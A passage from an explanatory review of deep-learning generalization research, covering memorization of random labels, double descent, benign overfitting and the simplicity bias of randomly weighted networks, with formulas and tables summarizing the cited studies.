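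To check that this explained the faster training, they replaced the trained filters of a small network with new ones drawn at random with the same covariance (the same overall pattern of variation). The new filters produced almost all of the speed-up, although they could not have held any information about particular images. In a network with three convolutional layers, they then computed starting filters for all three layers from the images, without using labels. After 100 updates on real labels, test accuracy was 40 percent, compared with 31 percent from an ordinary random start.

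The first round of training sometimes did harm because of its effect on the later layers. In those cases, many units in these layers had become so specialized that they responded to few held-out images. When the task changed, these units stopped activating, which left the network with less usable capacity. Widening the network reduced the problem.

Data augmentation makes this division between layers much sharper. Anagnostidis and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on random CIFAR-10 labels, using altered copies of the images that kept the random labels of their originals. They also blended pairs of images and their labels. They then classified each test image by a vote of the true labels of the 20 training images with the most similar internal features. Features from an untrained network gave 40.6 percent accuracy, and training on random labels without augmentation reduced this to 12.4 percent.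 Training on random labels with augmentation raised accuracy to 76.2 percent, not far below the 83.6 percent from true labels without augmentation. The network had still fit every random label, but only its last few layers held any trace of them, a result the researchers call benign memorization.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because augmentation adds a real pattern to the task. Even if a picture of a cat is arbitrarily labeled "giraffe", all crops of it share that label. Anagnostidis and colleagues argue that the network learns this pattern because it lacks the capacity to memorize each copy separately. When they gave every altered copy its own random label, the copies became harder to fit as their number grew, and eventually the network could not fit them within 5,000 epochs. When the copies shared a label, the features became more useful as the number of copies grew. If the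 argument is right, the network finds what the copies have in common when it cannot memorize them separately, which is a weaker tendency than preferring the shorter solution when it could use either. Learning was also slow, with no visible progress in the first 3,000 epochs.

Without augmentation, it is harder to say which layers hold the stored answers. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) reports that resetting just the last convolutional layer to its weights from earlier in training undid the memorization and restored accuracy to more than 90 percent of its peak before memorization. But *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) reports that resetting the final layers had little effect on how well networks recalled mislabeled examples, and concludes that the memory of an example is spread over many layers.

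Becker and colleagues' experiments with random-label prediction heads, the added output layers described in the previous section, suggest that the location of image-specific information is not fixed. In their ImageNet transformer, a head attached after the first layer predicted almost none of the random labels, and heads attached deeper predicted many more. They then added a penalty that discouraged features from which the last head could predict its labels. The last head's accuracy collapsed, but heads on layers 2 to 6 became more accurate. The penalty had moved the image-specific information to earlier layers. It also raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points, to 68.5 percent. On CIFAR-100, which has far fewer images per class, a similar penalty on a different network lowered test accuracy, so image-specific information that seems unnecessary for one dataset can be useful for another.

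Networks trained on partly random labels also retain more of the real pattern than their outputs reflect. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) trained a perceptron on MNIST with 80 percent of the labels randomized. The network scored 34 percent on the test set. They then took the outputs of one of its inner layers, found the directions in which each labeled class varied, and assigned each test image to the class whose directions it matched best. This simple classifier scored over 80 percent, although it used the same corrupted labels as the network.

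With ten classes and 80 percent of the labels randomized, about 28 percent of the images of a given digit still have the correct label, while each wrong label gets only 8 percent. A method that pools all the images with the same label can therefore recover the true classes if the features still separate them. This makes the result less surprising, but the experiment still shows that memorizing the wrong labels had not destroyed those features.

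### The right answer underneath the wrong one

Arithmetic has a known rule, so researchers can check whether a network is still following it when it gives a memorized answer. This is hard in image classification, where nobody can write down the rule. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a small transformer, the type of network used for language models, on 40,000 additions such as 1234+4321=5555. In 5 percent of the additions, they changed every digit of the sum.

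They focused on the first digit of the answer. By about step 4,000, the network gave the correct first digit even for additions it had only seen with a wrong sum. From about step 5,000, it began to switch to the wrong digits. By the end, it had memorized nearly all of them and was still almost perfect on new additions. In grokking, which a later section covers, memorization comes first instead.

Du and colleagues then used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to its intermediate layers, to see what answer each layer would give. For the mislabeled additions, the third of the four layers gave the correct digit about half the time and the memorized wrong one about 10 percent of the time. In the last layer, these figures were about 0 and 100 percent. The network was still computing the sum, then replacing it with the memorized answer in the last layer.

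A second task tested whether the memorized answers depend on this computation. The questions had the form "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", so the network had to find the mentor before it could find the crush. When Du and colleagues erased the mentor's identity from the middle layers, the network became considerably worse at recalling wrong answers from training, though its performance on new questions fell more. Knowing the mentor doesn't help to work out a wrong answer, and a lookup table would have gone straight from the question to the stored name.

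The network seems to recall by combining several partial cues rather than by matching one exact key. Disabling the attention heads (the parts that move information between words) that mattered most for reasoning hurt recall less than it hurt reasoning. If recall depended on an exact match, losing part of the key should have made it fail.

In the addition network, Du and colleagues traced a memorized answer to single neurons. For 3536+4028, the correct sum is 7564 and the memorized one is 6108. One influential neuron responded to sums in certain ranges both before and after memorization, but its activation for this one addition fell from 2.07 to 0.18 after memorization. When they restored the neurons' activations from before memorization, the network lost most of its wrong answers and returned to perfect accuracy on new additions. So the network stored the memorized sums as small local changes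 to the computation it used for adding, not separately. The networks were small and the share of wrong labels was low, and the experiment does not show what happens when there is no rule to build on.

A rule with a list of exceptions also takes less space than a full table. A table of 40,000 sums, each one of about 8,000 possible values, takes roughly 520,000 bits. Addition itself takes very few, and about 36,000 more would be enough to record which 2,000 sums are wrong and what the wrong answers are. A transformer of this size normally has around three million parameters, so this one probably had room for the whole table, yet it learned to add. This is evidence that training favors a rule where one exists.

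This is much weaker evidence that training favors short descriptions, because averaging gradients would produce the same outcome. The 38,000 correct sums pull the weights in a common direction and the 2,000 wrong ones mostly do not, so the network learns addition first. Gradient descent then proceeds in small steps, and the smallest change that fits a wrong sum is an adjustment to what the network already computes. None of this requires a short encoding. The network trained on the mentor questions had a redundant attention head, which would be unlikely in an encoding made as short as possible. Two heads picked up the same word, and Du and colleagues had to disable both to break the chain of reasoning.

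## Double descent: larger models that fit perfectly and err less

The addition network in the previous section had far more parameters than it needed to store its training data. When researchers train models of increasing size on the same noisy data, test error is often highest around the size at which a model has just enough parameters to fit every label. Larger models also fit every label but make fewer errors on new data. This bears on the question that the random-label test left open, because once training error is zero, any further fall in test error must come from a change in which perfect fit training finds.

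### Past the point of a perfect fit

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, named this pattern double descent. Test error falls as models grow, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold (the size at which a model is just large enough to fit its training data perfectly), and then falls again. Textbooks had described the first fall and the rise, which form a U-shaped curve because small models miss real patterns and large ones overfit. Wilson traces the second fall back another three decades, at least to work by Manfred Opper.

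Belkin and colleagues ran the clearest experiment, training networks on 10,000 MNIST digits. The first layer computed *N* fixed random features of each image, and linear regression set the weights on those features. They used the minimum-norm solution whenever more than one fit the data. The threshold is at *N* = 10,000, one feature per example, where the network could not classify new digits at all. Adding more features restored accuracy and eventually raised it above that of every network below the threshold. The kernel machine that these networks approach as *N* goes to infinity did better still.

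The norm of the weights also peaked at the threshold and then fell, and Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to this fall. More features give more ways to fit the data, so the smallest norm among them can be lower, and in this model a small norm means a smooth function. They illustrate this with two curves through the same ten points, one built from 40 random features and the other from 4,000. The norm, adjusted for the number of features, is about 695 for the first curve and 159 for the second, which looks much smoother. Past the threshold, then, adding parameters can make a model simpler as measured by its norm.

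They call the choice of the smoothest fit a form of Occam's razor, and prove a guarantee for labels without noise. If *h*\* is the true function and *h* is any function that fits the *n* training examples, then with high probability

max |*h*(*x*) − *h*\*(*x*)| < *A* · exp(−*B* (*n*/ln *n*)^(1/*d*)) · (‖*h*\*‖ + ‖*h*‖),

where *d* is the number of input dimensions and *A* and *B* are constants. A fit with a smaller norm gets a better guarantee. But the proof assumes that the true function has a finite norm of the same kind, so the objection of Sterkenburg and colleagues applies here too. The guarantee is also weak for images. With 784 pixels and 10,000 digits, (*n*/ln *n*)^(1/*d*) is about 1.01, so more data would hardly improve it.

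Belkin and colleagues found a similar curve in two-layer networks with every weight trained. On 4,000 MNIST digits, the curve peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or some 50 hidden units. That is one parameter for each pair of image and class. By the same count, they estimated, ImageNet might need a billion parameters. This rule does not hold for all networks, since Inception V3 memorized most of the random ImageNet labels with a small fraction of that number. The networks Belkin and colleagues trained had to match a target value at every output, whereas a classifier gets a label right if the correct output is the largest.

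### Size, training time and data

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the same curve in more realistic networks in *Deep Double Descent* (2019). They trained ResNet18s and five-layer convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and transformers on translation. Training was very long, up to 4,000 epochs for the ResNets. In some runs they gave a fixed share of the training images random wrong labels, which amounts to a random-label test on part of the data.

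| Task and network | Wrong labels | Peak over model size | Peak over training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional (SGD) | 0% | no | no |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional (SGD) | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0% | no | no |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 10% to 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 0% | yes | no |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional | 0% | yes | no |
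| Translation, transformer | 0% | yes | no |

The peak is large mainly when 10 to 20 percent of the labels are random. On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, test error usually leveled off around the threshold, and this plateau grew into a peak as label noise increased. No run with clean labels showed a peak over training time. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) also reports that a peak does not always appear at the threshold, although larger networks did better in its experiments with or without a peak.

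To cover size, time and data with one idea, Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a training procedure *T*:

EMC(*T*) = max { *n* : E[training error of *T* on *n* random examples] ≤ ε }.

"Deep Double Descent" defines a training procedure's effective model complexity as the size of the largest dataset it can fit almost perfectly, with average training error of at most ε, set to 0.1 in practice. The paper hypothesizes that raising this complexity lowers test error when the complexity is well below or well above the actual number of training examples, and may lower or raise it when the two are close, in the critical region. It acknowledges that it has no principled way to choose ε and no formal definition of "well below". This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because any unexpected rise in test error can be attributed to the critical region.

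Unlike Rademacher complexity, this measure depends on the labels. The experiments show that it must, because adding label noise moved the peak to larger networks. A table of true labels takes as much space as a table of noisy ones, so if networks stored a table in both cases, the peak should not have moved. True labels evidently take less capacity to fit, which is evidence against pure storage. However, a network could save the same capacity by giving similar images similar answers, without any compact algorithm.

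Longer training raises the effective complexity too. In a large ResNet18 trained on noisy CIFAR-10, test error fell, rose as the network came to fit the wrong labels, and then fell again. Arpit and colleagues had seen the first fall and the rise in networks that learned patterns before noise. Test error never fell a second time in a medium-sized network that could barely fit the data by the end of training, and it never rose in a very small one. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) measured smoothness during training in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with 20 percent noisy labels. In networks large enough to fit the data, the sensitivity of the output to small changes in the input also went through a double descent. So the late improvement in test error came with a smoother function, even though the networks still fit the noise.

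More data can hurt performance, because it moves the threshold to larger models. Transformers of some sizes translated worse when trained on 18,000 sentences than on 4,000, and convolutional networks of some widths did not improve with four times as many images.

Nakkiran and colleagues doubt that labels must be random to produce the peak in test error. They expect the same peak if a short program decides which labels to change and no network of the kind in use can learn that program, even though a perfect classifier could still get every label right. They did not run this experiment. If they are right, labels act as noise when the network cannot learn the rule that changed them, even if that rule is short.

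### The peak in linear regression

Nakkiran and colleagues offer an intuition for the peak. At the threshold, effectively only one model fits the data, and making it fit every wrong label badly distorts the rest of the function. Larger models can fit the data in many ways, and gradient descent finds one that fits the wrong labels with less distortion elsewhere. Nakkiran and colleagues leave the mechanism in deep networks as an open question, but in linear regression a formula gives the whole curve.

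Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, study labels of the form *y* = ⟨*x*, β⟩ + noise. In the simplest case the features are isotropic, meaning that they are independent and all have variance 1. Let *r*² be the squared length of the true weight vector β, σ² the variance of the noise, and *g* the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. For large models and datasets, the minimum-norm solution, which is also where gradient descent from zero ends up, has an excess error (squared error beyond the unavoidable noise) of

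σ² *g*/(1 − *g*) for *g* < 1,

*r*² (1 − 1/*g*) + σ²/(*g* − 1) for *g* > 1.

A single training example shows where the terms come from. Suppose noise shifts its label by *e*. With one feature of value *x*, the fit shifts the one weight by *e*/*x*, which is very large when *x* is near zero. With 100 features, the minimum-norm solution spreads the correction over all of them, and the squared error in the weights is only about *e*²/100. But one example gives information about β along only one direction out of 100, so the fit misses about 99 percent of *r*².

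Here are the values for *r*² = 5 and σ² = 1. The last column comes from a companion formula for the squared norm of the fitted weights.

| Parameters per example, *g* | Error from missed signal | Error from noise | Excess error | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.6 |

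Excess error does fall a second time, from 10.5 to 3.5, once there are two parameters per example. But the model with half a parameter per example has an error of only 1, so a second descent does not show that larger models are better. A smaller norm does not always help either. Between *g* = 2 and *g* = 10, the squared norm falls from 3.5 to 0.6 while the error rises, because the fitted weights are shrinking toward zero, and a model that always predicts zero would have an error of 5.

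The rows differ in more than model size, because every feature in this setup carries part of the signal, so the truth is spread over more weights in a larger model. Hastie and colleagues also work out cases where this doesn't happen. If the labels depend partly on features that the model lacks, adding features can bring it closer to the truth, and the lowest error can then lie beyond the threshold. If the features are all noisy readings of a few hidden factors, each extra reading improves the estimate of those factors. Error then falls steadily past the threshold and is lowest for infinitely large models, which is closer to what people see in neural networks. Training picks the minimum-norm solution in all of these cases, and whether that is a good choice depends on the data.

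The catch disappears if the model stays the same and the dataset grows, which is the case *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) examines. With 1,000 features, the table read from the bottom up gives an error of 4.6 for 100 examples, 3.5 for 500, 10.5 for about 900 and 1 for 2,000. Going from 500 examples to about 900 triples the error.

It is unclear how far this explains deep networks. Hastie and colleagues point out that the correspondence holds only when a network's weights stay close to their starting values during training. Such a network is effectively a linear model on fixed features, whereas ordinary networks learn their features.

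### Where the noise goes

Benign overfitting is a perfect fit to noisy labels that still predicts almost as well as the best possible model. Chatterjee and Zielinski's toy model from the previous section, in which each example has one private feature and all examples share another, shows how a wrong label can do little harm elsewhere. Take 100 examples and flip 20 of the labels. The minimum-norm solution gives the shared feature a weight of

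(80 − 20)/101 ≈ 0.59.

Each private weight makes up the difference for one training example, about 0.41 if the label is correct and −1.59 if it is flipped, so the model fits all 100 labels. A new example has a private feature that did not appear in training, so the output for it is 0.59 times the right answer. The flipped labels reduce the shared weight from 0.99 to 0.59, but the model still classifies every new example correctly because the output has the right sign.

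Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, prove when this happens in general. Order the directions in which the inputs vary from the largest variance, λ₁, to the smallest. The first *k* are the important ones, and the noise has to go into the rest. Up to constant factors, fitting the noise adds an error of

σ² (*k*/*n* + *n*/*R_k*), where *R_k* = (Σ λ_*i*)² / Σ λ_*i*²

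and both sums run over the directions after the *k*-th. *R_k* is an effective count of the minor directions, and equals their actual number if they all have the same variance. (The theorem fixes *k* as the smallest number for which the remaining variance, divided by λ_*k*₊₁, is at least a constant times *n*.) With 1,000 examples, 10 important directions and 100,000 equal minor ones, the noise adds about 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 times σ². With 5,000 minor directions, it adds about 0.21 times σ².

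A perfect fit is therefore harmless only if the unimportant directions greatly outnumber the examples and don't carry too much variance in total. If they carry too much, they absorb the signal as well as the noise. This happens in the isotropic example at *g* = 10, where noise adds only 0.1 to the error but the fit misses nine tenths of the signal.

These conditions are strict. Bartlett and colleagues show that when the inputs have infinitely many dimensions and the variance along the *k*th direction shrinks as a power of *k*, with a logarithmic correction, overfitting is benign for only one exponent of *k*. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that when the true relation is not linear in the features, the minimum-norm solution generally fails to approach the best linear predictor, however much data there is. Real networks seem to fall between benign and catastrophic overfitting,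 judging by the gradual rise in test error that Zhang and colleagues saw with partly corrupted labels.

### Stored examples on one side, features on the other

Test error alone does not show whether a model past its peak works in a different way from one before it. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, built a model at Anthropic that is small enough to inspect. Its input is a list of 10,000 numbers, called features, each of which is zero 99.9 percent of the time. The model compresses the list into two hidden numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

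*h* = *Wx*, *x*′ = max(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*, 0).

They trained it on datasets of different sizes and plotted the hidden pairs as points in a plane. With few training examples, the examples' points were evenly spaced around a circle, while the directions for the 10,000 features looked disordered. Each example had its own place, as in a lookup table. With many training examples, the directions for five features formed a pentagon, and the model largely ignored the other 9,995. Such a model can partly reconstruct any new input that contains one of those five features.

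Between these regimes, the hidden points followed no clear pattern and test error peaked. The task had no labels, so the reconstruction errors that are unavoidable when two numbers have to represent 10,000 features took the place of label noise.

The paper includes follow-up experiments by Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher. His replication showed the same regimes, but the models switched from storing examples to storing features at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, an unexplained difference. Changing the penalty on large weights did not move the switch, although it should have if the penalty were what limits the storage of examples. Changing how often features occur did move it. In models with two hidden numbers, the switch came once each feature had appeared roughly 10 times in the training data.

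Jermyn then repeated one example five times in a dataset of 30,000. The model stored that example in place of one of the five features. He explains this by comparing how much learning a feature and storing an example each lower the training loss. Learning a feature helps on every example that contains it, while storing an example helps with all its features, once for every copy. This predicts that the number of copies needed for storage grows in proportion to the dataset size divided by the number of features. His results matched the prediction for larger datasets, but smaller ones took more copies than predicted.

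If Jermyn is right, the model can switch from storing examples to storing features without any special preference for rules. It has room for very little, and training fills that room with whatever lowers the loss most. An overparameterized network has room for both examples and features, so they may compete much less there. Henighan and colleagues call their own account of memorization naive and expect it to be too simple for real networks. The peak is fairly robust. Marius Hobbhahn found it again with a tenth as many features, with other loss functions, and with an extra nonlinearity between the layers.

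### Removing the peak

The peak often disappears when training stops at the best moment. Nakkiran and colleagues report this for many of their settings, but not for ResNet18s on CIFAR-100 without label noise. They say their hypothesis predicts the disappearance, because a network whose training stops early never fits its training data and so never reaches the threshold. Belkin and colleagues had already suggested that early stopping and other regularization kept earlier researchers from noticing the curve.

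Tuned weight penalties have a similar effect. In the isotropic regression example, Hastie and colleagues show that the best penalty gives lower test error than the minimum-norm solution at every ratio of parameters to examples. In their example with hidden factors, however, the best penalty shrinks to zero as the model becomes very large. A peak is thus not inevitable at any model size. It appears when a model with barely enough parameters to fit the training data is trained to fit it perfectly. The second descent is still evidence of a preference among perfect fits, since it occurs in networks trained with no explicit penalty.

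Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, raise a different objection, about what the horizontal axis measures. Belkin and colleagues had also reported double descent for decision trees. They enlarged a single tree until it fit the data, then added more trees and averaged them. Curth and colleagues varied tree size and the number of trees separately. Test error followed an ordinary curve as a tree grew, and it kept falling as more trees were averaged. The peak came from plotting the two changes one after the other on the same axis. It moved or disappeared when Curth and colleagues changed the point at which they switched from larger trees to more trees.

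Linear regression has a similar switch. Curth and colleagues prove that when there are more features than examples, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to a two-step procedure. The first step finds *n* directions from the inputs alone, and the second fits *n* ordinary weights to those directions. Past the threshold, extra features therefore improve the directions without adding fitted weights. Curth and colleagues measure a model's effective number of parameters by how it weights the training labels when it predicts for new inputs. This number stops growing at the threshold, and plotting test error against it gives a U-shaped curve.

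This undermines the claim that double descent overturns classical statistics, at least for the methods they cover, which are trees, boosting and linear regression. They do not cover neural networks, where Nakkiran and colleagues got peaks by changing only the width or only the training time. The two sides largely agree that, past the threshold, a model with more raw parameters can be simpler by another measure, either the norm or the effective number of parameters. Wilson adds that larger models in the second descent can also be more compressible, a measure closer to description length that a later section covers. The blog post *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* goes further and infers that training picks the simplest of the models that fit, which a later section examines.

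Averaging several networks is another way to shrink the peak. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, tried this on CIFAR-10 with fully random labels, training eight convolutional networks at each of many widths. The best prediction for a randomly labeled image gives each class a probability of one tenth, for a loss of ln 10, or 2.303. Near the threshold, single networks had an average loss of 8.659 on test images with random labels, which means they were confidently wrong. The loss was lower again in wider networks, so double descent appears even when there is no pattern to find.

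Based on the published architecture, a network at that peak has about 76,000 parameters. The random labels take about 166,000 bits, so the network must store more than 2 bits per parameter, compared with 0.1 for the small Inception. The damage therefore occurs at a size where storing the random labels takes nearly all of the network's capacity.

Cheng and Spiegel compared these networks with an average over networks trained with added random noise and a mild penalty on large weights. The average had a loss of 2.303 at the same width and no visible peak. Averaging alone cannot explain the missing peak, because averaging 16 ordinarily trained networks on random labels shrank the peak but did not remove it. With 20 percent random labels, averaging 32 or more networks did remove it. This is consistent with the idea that networks at the threshold all fit the training labels but make wildly different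 predictions elsewhere, and that these errors partly cancel when averaged.

### Double descent in current models

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) observes that double descent generally does not appear when researchers measure how the performance of language models and vision transformers changes with size. It suggests early stopping and other regularization as the likely reason. Double descent does appear in language models trained on datasets near the limit of what the models can store, as a later section describes.

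Diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise, also show double descent. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 29,000 to 240 million parameters on small grayscale photographs of faces. In one series they used 2,048 faces, each with eight fixed noisy copies. Test loss fell, rose to a peak where the network could just fit all the copies, and fell again, but it leveled off above its first minimum.

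This happens because, with a finite set of images, the function that best removes noise from the training data steers every noisy input back toward the training images. Urfin and colleagues find that the usual preference for well-behaved fits is fully active past the peak and leads the network toward this memorizing function. In this task, the same preference that helps a classifier absorb wrong labels produces something like a lookup table of the training faces.

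In a simplified model that Urfin and colleagues could solve exactly, test loss began to rise once the number of random features passed the number of images, and it peaked only when the number of features passed the number of noisy copies of those images. Real diffusion models train on each image with a thousand or more noise patterns, which moves the peak to enormous model sizes. The overfitting that practitioners observe would then occur during the long rise before the peak. The experiments used a single dataset and fairly small networks, so the sizes may differ in practice. When the researchers stopped training at the best moment, test loss fell steadily as networks grew, and large networks stopped early did better than any small network trained to the end.

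## Networks drawn at random: simplicity without gradient descent

Past the peak of double descent, larger networks generalize better from the same data, although nothing in their loss favors simplicity. In linear models, the preference for simplicity comes from gradient descent, which starts at zero and converges to the minimum-norm solution. In deep networks, some or all of it could come from the architecture instead.

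Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, used stochastic gradient descent to fit two models perfectly to CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 with 269,722 parameters scored 92 percent on the test set, while a linear model with 298,369 parameters, which worked from pixel values and products of pairs of pixels, scored 49 percent. The training method was the same and the parameter counts were close, so the architecture must matter a great deal. A more direct test of its role is to skip training, set a network's weights at random, and see which functions it computes.

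### What random weights compute

An architecture maps each setting of its parameters to one function, and many settings can give the same function. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied this map in a network small enough to count individual functions. The network takes seven binary digits, passes them through two hidden layers of 40 units each, and outputs 0 or 1. Seven digits give 128 possible inputs, so each function is a string of 128 outputs, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. The network can express almost all of them. If they were all equally likely, ten billion random draws would almost certainly not produce the same function twice.

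In fact, a few functions turned up again and again. When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions by frequency, the *r*-th most common had a probability close to

*P*(*r*) = 1/(*r* · ln 2^128) ≈ 1/(89*r*).

According to this formula, the most common function accounts for about 1 percent of all draws. Changing the distribution of the random weights made little difference. The formula fits the common functions well without adjustable constants. The rare functions are too improbable to appear in a sample, so the estimate that probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude is an extrapolation.

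To measure complexity, they listed the 128 inputs in numerical order and compressed the string of answers with the Lempel–Ziv method. This method reads along the string and cuts it into "words", copying from earlier parts of the string wherever it can. The complexity is

*K*(*f*) = log₂ 128 × (average number of words, reading forwards and backwards),

with a minimum of 7 for a string that never changes. Evenness gives the string 1010…, which needs three words (a 1, a 0, and one long copy), so its complexity is 21. An irregular string needs many more words. All the functions that turned up often had low complexity. The same was true when the researchers measured complexity by the length of the shortest logical formula they could find, or by how readily the output changes with the input.

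This agrees with a bound from algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that studies Kolmogorov complexity:

*P*(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*),

where *a* and *b* depend on the map but not on the function. The maximum probability thus falls exponentially as complexity rises. The reasoning resembles the design of Morse code, which gives common letters short signals. Anyone who knows the map can work out how likely each function is and give the likely ones short names, of about log₂(1/*P*) bits. The map plus the name then describes the function completely. A network's map is itself short to describe (read in the parameters, build the network, run it on every input), so a likely function must have a short description. The argument does not run the other way. It allows simple functions to be rare, and as Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge, it does not prove that a map has any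 bias at all. The evidence for that is the sampling.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) gives a more concrete reason to expect the bias. Suppose a small network with *w* units per layer fits the data and sits inside a larger, deeper network with *W* units per layer. In each layer of the large network, only the weights leading into the *w* units in use must stay near particular values, which is about *wW* of the layer's *W*² weights. The others can vary freely because the spare units have no effect on the output. With *w* = 10 and *W* = 1,000, about 99 percent of the weights are free. A function that needs every unit leaves no weights free, so it fills far less of the parameter space.

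Madhow and Wang prove that a network picked at random from all the parameter settings that fit *n* noiseless examples will mispredict a new input with probability at most about *wdWD*/*n*, ignoring constants and logarithms. A bound based on the large network's capacity would grow at least with its parameter count, about *W*²*D*. Simplicity here means the size of the smallest network that explains the data, which is closer to description length than to weight norm or smoothness. Random selection includes no criterion for simplicity, yet most of the solutions it produces behave like the small network.

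### Do trained networks find the same functions?

Even if random weights favor simple functions, gradient descent might favor different ones. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared what each favors. They trained a perceptron with two hidden layers of 1,024 units a million times, from different random starts, to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones using 10,000 training images. They counted two trained networks as the same function if they agreed on 100 test images. By this definition, about 10^30 functions fit the training data.

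They also estimated how often each function would appear if they drew weights at random and kept only the draws that fit the training data. Doing this literally would take far too long, so they instead sampled directly from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that a randomly weighted network approaches as its layers become infinitely wide.

The two methods had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.70 percent of the outcomes of gradient descent and 99.96 percent of those of random sampling. Gradient descent averaged 1.88 percent error on the test images and random sampling 1.61 percent. The probabilities also agreed well for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), for a recurrent network on film reviews, and for several variants of gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture, rather than any special property of gradient descent,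 is the main reason these networks generalize.

The match is less surprising than the figure of 10^30 suggests. Only about 167,000 of those functions get three or fewer of the 100 images wrong, so any two methods that are right 98 percent of the time will mostly produce functions from this smaller set. Mingard and colleagues also found that each image had its own chance of being misclassified, roughly independent of the others. Much of the agreement may therefore come from both methods tending to misclassify the same few images. That is still informative, since the sampling method involves no gradient descent, but it is a weaker result than two methods independently arriving at the same function out of 10^30 equally likely ones.

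### Weakening the bias

Most changes to a network hardly affect its bias toward simple functions, which makes it hard to show that the bias causes good generalization. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found a way to weaken the bias. They used ten-layer networks on the same 7-bit inputs, with tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. They drew the starting weights from a bell curve and varied its width, σ_*w*. In a deep tanh network with large weights, a small difference between inputs can grow from layer to layer until the outputs are nearly unrelated. Random weights then produce complex functions much more often.

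Networks with σ_*w* = 1 and σ_*w* = 8 were trained on 64 of the 128 inputs until they fit perfectly, then tested on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the networks with σ_*w* = 8, which have the weaker bias toward simple functions, did much worse. When it was very complex, both did badly. The networks with σ_*w* = 1 tended to settle on functions simpler than the target, and those with σ_*w* = 8 on functions more complex than it.

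Even at σ_*w* = 8, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average one, but this bias is too weak to make simple functions likely overall, because the number of functions with complexity *K* grows as 2^*K*. If each function's probability falls as 2^(−*K*), the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely, which is close to what the researchers measured at σ_*w* = 1. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8*K*), the network will usually produce a complicated function. Functions of complexity 100 are then together 2^16, or about 65,000, times as likely as those of complexity 20, although each one is individually far less likely.

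Larger starting weights also change the path that gradient descent takes, so the comparison does not isolate the bias perfectly. Mingard and colleagues partly address this with a calculation that uses no information about the path of training. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs is correct on all *m* random training examples with probability (1 − ε)^*m*. They multiplied this probability by the frequency of each level of complexity among random weights, and the product predicted the complexity of the trained networks' functions well for both values of σ_*w* and several sizes of training set.

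The same pattern appeared in perceptrons trained on 1,000 MNIST or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, where test error rose with σ_*w* and with the number of layers. Here the researchers measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, the measure of jaggedness that Arpit and colleagues introduced.

### Why random labels get through

Even a learner that always picked the shortest program would memorize random labels, as an earlier section explained, so the bias in random weights is compatible with memorization. Fitting a training set *S* rules out every function that gets a training label wrong and leaves the others in their original proportions:

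*P*(*f* | *S*) = *P*(*f*)/*P*(*S*) if *f* fits *S*, and 0 if it does not,

where *P*(*S*) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. If the labels follow a rule, some of the functions that remain are simple, and these dominate. If the labels are random, no simple function fits them, so everything that remains is about as complex as the table of labels.

When Valle Pérez and colleagues randomized more of the labels in two-class versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, their estimate of *P*(*S*) fell by many orders of magnitude. In the 2025 experiments on MNIST, strongly biased networks also lost much of their advantage over weakly biased ones when a quarter or half of the training labels were wrong. Wrong labels weaken Madhow and Wang's theorem too. With *m* wrong labels, its guarantee becomes roughly *W*(*wD* + *m*)*d*/*n*. For a network 1,000 units wide, the guarantee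 is empty when more than about one label in a thousand is wrong.

Gradient descent and random sampling do differ on random labels. There are 2^*n* ways to assign two-class labels to *n* images, and their probabilities add up to 1, so random weights produce a given set of labels with probability 2^(−*n*) on average. For 50,000 images that is about 10^(−15,000). Nobody could find such a fit by drawing weights at random, yet gradient descent took only a few times longer to fit random labels than true ones. It can evidently reach functions that occupy almost none of the parameter space, so the bias toward simplicity does not limit what training can find, though it may determine which function training finds when several fit.

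### Training by guesswork

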